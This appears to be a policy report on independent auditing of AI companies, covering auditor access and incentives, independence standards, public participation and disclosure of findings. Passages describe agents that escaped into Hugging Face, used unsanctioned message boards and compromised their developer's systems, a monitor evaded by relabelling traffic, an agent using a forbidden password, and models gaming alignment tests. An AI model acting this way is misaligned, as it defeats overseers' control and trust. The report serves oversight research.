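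Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also worry that an evaluator will find evidence of wrongdoing that exposes them to lawsuits or damages their reputation. Outsiders should take this reason for refusing access much less seriously than the need to protect model weights, because finding such problems is one of the purposes of an audit. But when a company refuses a request, outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, so it matters that evaluators can publish a list of refusals.

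Shallow access makes an audit's result less informative. In the earlier example, an audit caught 70% of unsafe companies, and a clean report raised a reader's confidence that a company was safe from 50% to 75%. Suppose that half of the unsafe companies can keep the auditor away from the system where their problem lies. The audit then catches only 35% of unsafe companies, and a clean report raises confidence to 58%. A reader who doesn't know about the restriction will still be 75% confident, so the company gains from both the report and the restriction.

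Not every audit needs full access to a model's inner workings. An auditor can check the hiring software's selection rates from its logs without seeing the model's weights, and asking for more would add risk and expense. Full access is most worthwhile when the model is far more capable than its predecessors, or when the decision to release it depends on the audit's result. To check a claim about how a company supervises its AI agents, an auditor needs access to the monitoring system and the staff who run it more than to the weights.

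Evaluators also need the capacity to use what they see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In six days at OpenAI, two capable organisations received more evidence than they could read themselves, and wider access would have added to it.

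## Who should choose and pay the auditor, and who else should take part?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose two firms offer to audit the hiring software, and one has a reputation for failing products. The company can get a good report by hiring the other firm, without bribing or threatening anybody, and auditors who want work will notice which firm got the job.

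Banks shopped around like this before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. Fees for other work can have the same effect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions as its consultant.

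An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to do another assessment. OpenAI picked all four assessors for its November 2026 pilot, and any of them that wants a second assessment has a reason not to offend OpenAI.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The most direct evidence that changing these incentives works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a licensed auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

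In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

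Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from the pool |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
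| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a report of compliance was correct about 66% of the time in the ordinary system and 92% of the time in the reformed one.

Many of the false readings were just low enough to pass. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings in the ordinary system were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The ordinary fee was also less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

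The more honest audits led plants to cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

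They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements, for instance, would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

### What carries over to AI

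Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired them. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives rather than their character or training, and there is little reason to think AI auditors would respond differently to such incentives.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt remedies that let the company keep choosing its auditor. Gujarat's ordinary system already required auditors to renew their licences every two years and to stop auditing a plant after three. The regulator could revoke the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Under these apparently strict rules, auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

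Pollution is easier to check than most claims about AI, though. A second team can sample the same pipe with the same equipment a week later. With a good audit trail, a second auditor could recalculate the hiring software's selection rates or repeat a test on the same version of a model. But two competent auditors can disagree about whether a recruiter's oversight is meaningful or a risk is acceptable, and paying them to agree would reward conventional opinions.

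Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Most AI companies face nothing comparable after a bad voluntary audit, so more truthful reports might change their behaviour less.

In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked, and more firms volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. Hiring software could support a similar market, because it has many sellers and auditors can calculate the main results. Frontier AI, by contrast, has a handful of developers and few organisations able to assess them.

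### Taking the choice away from the company

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of what each company invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different company after a set period.

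A voluntary fund is vulnerable because a company can stop paying into it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is partly protected because Meta cannot take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust. But the board still needs further payments from Meta to continue.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies pay in advance. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign the work. A company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would receive fees for completing an agreed plan, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's second measurements.

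The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The objection to all such schemes is that companies would lobby the administrator for lenient evaluators, and evaluators would lobby it for work. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both groups from its governance and have an outside body approve its budget, but they acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

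Governments could also appoint auditors or do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models and supervise private auditors for much of the rest.

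This would be expensive, since a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Governments are also often slow to hire specialists. The comparison describes who does audits in each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. A government that depends on a developer for defence or economic growth may not be impartial.

### Licences, cooling-off periods and disclosure

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California created a voluntary designation for them in September 2026, and Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each licence cover only a particular kind of work, so an IVO licensed to assess classroom tutoring software would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability. An overseer would inspect a sample of each IVO's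 evaluations and could withdraw its licence. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

Licensing excludes incompetent auditors, but a company that can choose among licence holders can still look for the most lenient one. In Connecticut, it would have another reason to do so, because a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

A cooling-off period stops people from auditing a company too soon after working there, or from joining it too soon after auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later join the companies they assessed to regulators who take jobs in the industries they oversaw. But developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and a long ban on returning to industry could deter them from becoming evaluators. A ban on assessing a recent employer is easier to accept, at least when the evaluator's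 organisation is large enough to send someone else.

Disclosure is the least restrictive remedy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could require evaluators to reveal financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, as financial auditors must. The main standard so far is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a network of outside evaluators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. OpenAI later chose both Transluce and METR as assessors, so two of its assessors had helped to write the rules on what counts as independent.

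AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions leave large gaps. The checklist covers whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One member of the assessment team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, which went further than that question required.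 By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor the following year. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers of a report would want to know about a rival's investment.

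In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, the AI Evaluator Forum has since added that frontier companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. These conditions address control and fees better than they address evaluators' hopes of a future job or another invitation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines twelve evaluation projects, found that AEF-1 fitted some of them imperfectly because the forum had designed it for outside evaluations of developers' systems.

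In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) contends that many of the forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism. Such ties are a reason for disclosure, but they don't show that a particular finding is wrong. Evaluators can criticise the companies that give them access, as Apollo recently did when it complained publicly about OpenAI.

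### Too few auditors

All of these remedies are harder to apply when there are few auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, identified 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did directly relevant work. Far fewer could assess a frontier developer from the inside, and Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

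Suppose eight organisations are capable of assessing a developer's monitoring system. Three have recently worked for the developer, one did last year's assessment and has to rotate out, and two are fully booked. An administrator who assigns the work at random then has two candidates, and the developer can easily guess which one will be assigned.

Stricter rules on independence therefore need to come with money to train new auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the common fund for training and new entrants. They would also test evaluators by mixing simulated cases into the evaluators' normal work, as some forensic laboratories do. But there is still no settled definition of a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence that should be required of outside evaluators of the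 riskiest general-purpose models. The Commission has since published a report on the discussion.

A small profession may also have a narrow outlook. Evaluators and developers often know each other socially and have similar ideas about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same problems. Hiring more people from the same circle would not help much.

### What other people can contribute

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and do more to protect companies. Kalkar and colleagues raise a similar concern about recent American proposals, which focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Evaluators might become very good at answering developers' questions but learn little about how AI affects schools or workplaces.

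Different groups can contribute at each stage of an audit. The table uses the hiring software as an example.

| Group | Setting the scope | Gathering evidence | Reading the findings | Checking repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Name harms that the company does not measure | Describe rejections, try the software | Judge whether the explanations are clear and useful | Report whether the problem comes back |
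| Recruiters and engineers | Identify controls that people skip | Explain how the work is really done | Correct factual mistakes | Say whether the new procedure survives a busy week |
| Employers that use the software | Describe their settings and uses | Supply records of interviews and hires | Decide whether to keep using it | Compare results before and after |
| Civil society groups | Spot patterns across many complaints | Send in matched test CVs | Question the conclusions publicly | Follow up after publicity fades |
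| Regulators | Explain what the law requires | Demand records | Decide whether to act | Order a new test |

Applicants can change the result of an audit by helping to set its scope. Suppose a disability group asks the auditor to check whether people who use screen readers can finish the software's timed assessment. The auditor finds that 40% of them run out of time, compared with 10% of other applicants. The usual comparison of selection rates would have missed this if the software discarded unfinished applications before calculating the rates.

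An audit of a product in use often needs cooperation from both the developer and the customer, because the customer has records that the developer lacks but may not know how the system works. When Michigan's state auditor examined the unemployment agency's automated system, the agency depended on an outside supplier for data and failed to provide complete, timely answers.

None of these groups is neutral. An employer might prefer not to learn that its hiring software was biased, because rejected applicants could sue the employer too. Recruiters may keep quiet to protect their jobs, and campaigners may concentrate on their own issue. The auditor has to check what they say as carefully as what the company says.

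### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook's civil rights audit, which ran from 2018 to 2020, is a well-known example of large-scale participation. Facebook commissioned it after pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, led the work with lawyers from the civil rights firm Relman Colfax. They consulted more than 100 organisations, whose concerns shaped the audit's topics, including voter suppression, hate speech and discriminatory advertising. They published two interim reports and a final one.

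The auditors criticised some of Facebook's decisions. In March 2019 the company banned praise and support for white nationalism, and that June the auditors said the ban was too narrow because it covered only explicit references. Their final report, in July 2020, described some of Facebook's recent decisions as serious setbacks for civil rights, including the decision to leave up posts by President Trump that made false claims about postal voting.

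Facebook made some changes, such as creating a senior civil rights position, but Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said it would not adopt every recommendation. It is harder to tell what led to other improvements. Facebook agreed, for example, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode, but did so to settle lawsuits.

Civil rights groups used the audit's criticisms as evidence, but they did not conclude that Facebook had become trustworthy. The final report appeared during an advertising boycott that several of the groups had organised. The day before, their leaders had met Facebook's executives and said afterwards that they were disappointed. Participation helped to produce a report that people believed, and its findings gave them further reason to doubt Facebook.

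### Participation and tokenism

Companies can also consult people mainly for appearances. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on city planning, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, calls it tokenism to inform, consult or placate people while those in charge keep the right to decide. By that standard, the civil rights groups had real influence over what Facebook's auditors examined but much less over what Facebook did afterwards.

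Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that audits directly involve the people whom AI systems are most likely to harm, based on an anonymous survey of 152 people in the field and interviews with 10 of its leaders. The survey and interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners think, but they did not compare audits with and without such participation. The case for participation therefore lacks the kind of experimental support that the Gujarat study provides for changing how auditors are chosen and paid.

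An insincere company can hold a meeting about as easily as a sincere one, so consultation alone is a weak signal. It is a stronger signal if the company lets participants add a criterion before anyone knows the result, lets them publish a dissent alongside the report, or promises in advance to answer each recommendation in writing. These commitments are riskier for a company that expects to ignore what it hears. Participants also need to be paid for their time, and the money could come from a common fund so that they don't depend on the company either.

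Confidentiality limits participation less than companies might suggest. Applicants can say which harms an audit should cover, or whether a fix worked, without seeing a model's weights. For later stages, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the findings.

The problem is more serious for frontier models. Developers can't openly discuss ways around their safeguards, and a risk that threatens everyone has no obvious group to consult. A small panel of public representatives could examine the evidence in confidence, but its members couldn't fully explain their conclusions to the people they represent, who might suspect that the company had won them over. The public can still help decide how much risk is acceptable and which incidents developers should have to report. Outsiders who have suffered an incident can also contribute technical evidence. A company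 in Hugging Face's position, for example, can check a developer's account of a break-in against its own server logs without seeing the model.

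## How much of an audit can be made public, and in what form?

The contract usually settles in advance how much of an audit outsiders will read, so even a thorough audit can leave the public knowing almost nothing. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure: no public information, a statement that a review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. They assume that the developer receives the full findings at every level.

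### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to review every alarm about its AI agents within a day. In June there were 2,000 alarms. Staff reviewed 1,700 on time and ignored the other 300, which were all of one type. An evaluator reads 100 of the 300, chosen at random, and finds three that show an agent trying to use a password it had no permission to use.

| Level | What the public reads | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't infer |
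|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No publication | Nothing | Whether any outsider has ever looked |
| Statement | "We reviewed the company's monitoring of its AI agents from 6 to 24 July." | An outsider examined the monitoring | Whether the outsider found a problem |
| Summary | "Staff reviewed most alarms on time. We found a gap in how they handle one type and recommend closing it." | The monitoring has a weakness that the evaluator thinks is worth fixing | How many alarms staff missed, and whether any were genuine |
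| Detailed report | "Staff reviewed 1,700 of 2,000 alarms within a day, so the company did not follow its policy. We read a random 100 of the 300 unopened alarms, and three were genuine." | Staff missed 15% of alarms, probably including about nine genuine ones | Whether agents misbehaved without setting off an alarm |

Readers of the detailed report can check how the evaluator reached the estimate of nine, which comes from applying the 3% rate to all 300 alarms. With a sample of 100, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to a little over 20, and readers may disagree about whether that range is tolerable. Readers of the summary have to accept the word "gap", which could describe one missed alarm or 1,000.

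Charnock and colleagues also expect pressure to leave near misses out of summaries. If all three attempts to use the password failed, the developer could argue that nothing happened and that the summary need not mention the attempts, even though they are the best evidence that the unopened alarms matter.

The meaning of a bare statement depends on what the parties agreed beforehand. If they agreed to publish only a statement, it would read the same after a good review or a terrible one, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the public may wrongly take the review as evidence that the company's practices are adequate. The parties may instead have agreed to publish a report, with an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not the review's purpose and dates. A statement with no report after it is then bad news. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, a reader's confidence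 in a company fell from 50% to 12.5% when the company stayed silent after an audit that everyone knew about. The real drop should be smaller, because a developer might block a report for reasons other than a bad result. Readers can also make this inference only if they know about the clause.

### What a usable report contains

A precise finding can still mislead someone who applies it too widely. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator specifies, and would not let a company apply it to a whole family of models or a brand. The table lists what a report needs to state, with entries from an imaginary audit of the hiring software.

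| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3, for applications from January to June. We did not examine video interviews or customers' own changes to the settings. |
| Criteria | The lower recommendation rate must be at least 0.80 of the higher one, under the company policy in force in January. |
| Access given and refused | We had the original logs and interviewed six engineers. The company refused to let us read managers' emails. |
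| Assurance level | AAL-2. We relied less on the company's word than a basic audit would, but might not have detected altered logs. |
| Methods | We counted all 2,000 applicants and did not use a sample. |
| Findings, with evidence | Version 3 recommended 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.70, so it does not meet the criterion. |
| Reservations | We can't tell whether managers knew about the gap before release. |
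| Redactions, and whether they matter | The company removed the list of factors that the software weighs. This does not affect our finding. |
| The company's response | It accepts the finding, and its head of engineering will retrain the software by 1 October. It rejects our advice to withdraw version 3 until then, because customers have no replacement. |

These entries are most useful together. A reader who sees that the company refused access to the emails can understand why the auditor doesn't know what managers knew. If the report left out the refusal, the reservation would look like the auditor's shortcoming.

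Reports on AI agents need more detail about methods. An agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. An evaluator who gives an agent few tools may conclude that it can't break into a network when a better-equipped agent running the same model could. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report which claim their setup was designed to test. A test of an agent with ordinary tools can't support a claim about the most it could do.

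The company's response also needs enough detail for someone to check it later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company name who will carry out each recommendation and by when, and explain why it rejects any important ones. The company would then publish progress updates, and the evaluators could return to check whether the fixes worked. If the two sides still disagree about a finding, they can publish the disagreement alongside it.

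### Different versions for different readers

Some readers need information that would be harmful or useless to others. Tiered reporting, which Kalkar and colleagues support, gives each group its own version of the findings. A regulator investigating the hiring company might receive the applicants' records and the full list of factors the software weighs. Employers using the software might receive, in confidence, the ratios for the kinds of jobs they advertise and advice on which settings to change. The public would receive a report like the one in the table.

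In the example about alarms, the public version could reveal that staff had ignored one type of alarm and missed real warnings. Only the regulator's version would name the type, at least until staff began to review those alarms, because anyone who knew which alarms nobody read could exploit that knowledge.

Evaluators can sometimes describe surprisingly specific weaknesses in public. During its work at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described this flaw in its public *Frontier Risk Report*.

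Tiered reporting becomes misleading if the versions differ in their conclusions as well as their evidence. If a regulator reads that the software "does not meet the criterion" while the public reads that it "has room for improvement", the public version serves as publicity for the software. The auditor should therefore write every version, keep the conclusions the same across them, and tell each group what kinds of information the other versions contain. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report would make later changes to it detectable.

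It also matters whether the recipients of the fullest version can act on it. Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears Transluce's appeals over access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body when a concern is especially serious or the developer has failed to resolve it. A government body would be more independent than OpenAI's committee, but it would also need the power to act.

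### What assessors of frontier developers may publish

The 2026 assessments gave outsiders different amounts of control over their reports. Transluce announced its terms for working with OpenAI, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's, and METR (2026) explains the terms of its August investigation with Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in. The table compares these with the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, which Charnock and colleagues describe.

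| Assessment | What stays out of the public report | What the assessor can tell readers about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on four developers | Some supporting context, though METR did not need the developers' approval to publish | That METR omitted some context, but not where it did so each time |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Any non-public information that OpenAI chose to remove, beyond the scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI removed anything important that the parties could not agree how to describe |
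| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | How the missing information limits its conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI had the broadest redaction right in the August investigation, where it could remove almost anything not already public. METR and Redwood tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each gap. They also put a statement at the top of the report to warn readers if an important gap remained undescribed. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces this statement, in which METR and Redwood say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what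 they note in the text.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such comments can make a report fairer and more accurate, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may soften a sentence that was already fair, and readers can't compare the drafts. METR at least disclosed that it had made such changes, and a list of the main ones would let readers judge them.

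The statement about redactions can't reassure readers about questions that the investigators never examined. According to Redwood Research, nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. They report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The agreement did not cover why OpenAI missed those chances, which is an obvious question about accountability.

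Transluce controls what its report says and concludes, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If such a model deceived its users in tests and OpenAI's released models did not, Transluce could publish only the reassuring results from the released models. It could tell the public that a restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the board's committee would see the unpublished results. But the main reason for working inside a developer is to study risks that arise before release, so this restriction keeps some of the most valuable findings from the public.

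Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to "request" redactions, and Transluce can appeal against them, as it can against refusals of access. Apollo's terms, unlike Transluce's, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding, which might leave readers with a criticism they can't check.

Apollo plans two reports, one on the behavior that OpenAI's training rewards and another on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's attempts to subvert controls. It faces an unusual restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo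 can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal attestation makes the company responsible for the statement. But interviews are especially useful for learning things nobody wrote down, which are also the things Apollo is least able to prove by other means. OpenAI can therefore keep the most damaging statements out of the report by declining to confirm them. Readers who learn of a refusal won't know whether the statement was false or merely embarrassing.

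### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. The right matters most when a developer withholds evidence, because without it a clean report can look the same whether the evaluator saw everything or very little.

Suppose 100 evaluators each publish a clean report. Seventy saw all the evidence they needed, and 90% of their conclusions are correct. The other 30 did not, and 60% of theirs are correct. If evaluators aren't allowed to mention missing evidence, readers can't tell the two groups apart and should be 81% confident in every report. If all evaluators are allowed to mention it, readers can be 90% confident in a report without a warning and 60% confident in one with a warning. Because this permission helps open developers and hurts secretive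 ones, granting it is a fairly good signal that a developer does not intend to withhold much.

The right to criticise access also makes silence informative, because an evaluator who could criticise its access and doesn't is implicitly vouching for it. Readers can't infer this if the evaluator is bound by a confidentiality agreement. Because Apollo was free to criticise its access, the public learned of the dispute over the pilot's scope months before the work was due to end.

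Standard wording would make warnings easier to compare. Transluce plans to document the conditions it works under using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see which developers regularly refused a particular kind of access. But a warning can't replace the missing evidence. A reader told that a redaction "affects our conclusions" knows to be less confident, but not whether the truth is better or worse than the report suggests.

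### When the company writes the summary

Readers often learn about an audit from the company's announcement rather than the auditor's report. In January 2021, HireVue announced the results of ORCAA's audit of its software for assessing job candidates, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". A reader could easily have thought this applied to all of HireVue's assessments.

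ORCAA had examined only a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it did not support HireVue's broader claim. The audit did not cover the most criticized uses, including analyzing candidates' faces and predicting their job performance. HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis, so some readers may have assumed that the auditor had reviewed that too. Readers had to accept conditions on the report's use before they could see it, which made the mistake harder to discover.

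HireVue gave this impression by quoting a favourable sentence without making clear how little of its business the sentence described. It did not need to alter the report or invent a finding. A more accurate announcement would have been barely longer, though less useful for selling the other products. It would have said that ORCAA examined one type of assessment for early-career candidates, and it would have listed what the audit left out.

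A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the auditor's approval for any summary that uses the auditor's name, or by letting the auditor publish a correction. Auditors can also refuse the work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research states that it does not accept work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. Neither protection helps much if the company publishes its own account before the auditor has seen it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on METR and Redwood's investigation. OpenAI may have described their work fairly, but METR did not see the report before publication and so could not correct it in advance.

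### Detailed quarterly reports or summaries?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. They argue that readers could then examine the evidence, separate firm conclusions from tentative ones, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Other developers could also learn from the weaknesses the evaluators found.

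In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives another reason to prefer evidence to verdicts. Cotra, who worked on the August investigation at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game such tests. If evaluators publish only their judgements, other researchers can't find mistakes in them or develop better standards.

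A financial auditor's opinion on a company's accounts can be short because long, public standards define the work behind it. When an AI evaluator writes that a model is "unlikely to subvert its controls", readers have no comparable standard to show what the evaluator must have checked. A summary is less of a problem for hiring software, because a few counts and a ratio contain most of the evidence.

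The main argument for publishing every quarter is that AI companies change their systems quickly. With annual reports, the latest one is six months old on average and may cover a model the company no longer uses. Quarterly reports reduce the average age to about six weeks, not counting the time it takes to write them. They also make it easier to see whether a company fixed an old problem or let it return.

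Writing detailed reports takes time away from investigation, though. If each one takes a team three weeks, four a year take 12 weeks, and few teams can do this work at all. Including more evidence also gives the developer more passages to review and dispute, which may delay publication, and increases the risk of revealing something dangerous. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be less willing to take part voluntarily. If a developer would not allow a detailed report, publishing a summary is better than publishing nothing.

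Summaries also reach people who will not read a 100-page report. If they used standard ratings, customers could quickly compare developers, provided that the evaluators had examined similar things in similar ways. Otherwise, a developer that allowed only a shallow review could get a better rating than one that let evaluators find its problems.

Evaluators could combine the two formats by publishing a summary every quarter, with the main numbers and any refusals of access, and a detailed report whenever the evidence has changed substantially. This would save work when little has happened. But the evaluator, not the developer, would have to decide what counts as substantial, since a developer would be tempted to say that little had changed in any quarter with bad results.

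A detailed report is also worth the effort only if redaction rights are narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not merely unfavourable findings. "Commercially sensitive" is the weakest of these limits, because almost any serious safety problem could cost a company sales. The contract could restrict the term to trade secrets and unreleased products, and name someone other than the developer to settle disputes.

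Developers also want time to fix weaknesses before they are made public, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, and computer-security researchers commonly give companies a similar grace period. But without a deadline, a developer could use the delay to avoid publication without ever admitting it. If the evaluator found the 300 unopened alarms in July, the contract might allow 60 days for repairs and then let the evaluator publish, whether or not the developer had finished.

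## What keeps companies from publishing audit findings?

Outsiders still learn about AI companies' safety practices mainly from the companies themselves, and some companies tell them very little. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on what the companies had made public. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

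A low grade may mean that a company is careless or only that it discloses little, and readers of the index can't always tell which. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work like its own, where the company publishes its models' weights and customers can add the safety controls they need. Published weights let outsiders test a model, but an auditor would need Mistral's records to find out what its staff knew before releasing it.

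The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and its reviewers include prominent researchers who share its concerns, so other reviewers might have graded less harshly. Its count of how many companies answered its questionnaire is harder to dispute. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says companies had little or no interest in the questionnaire at first, so five out of nine is an improvement. But answering a questionnaire differs from publishing an audit because the company chooses its own answers.

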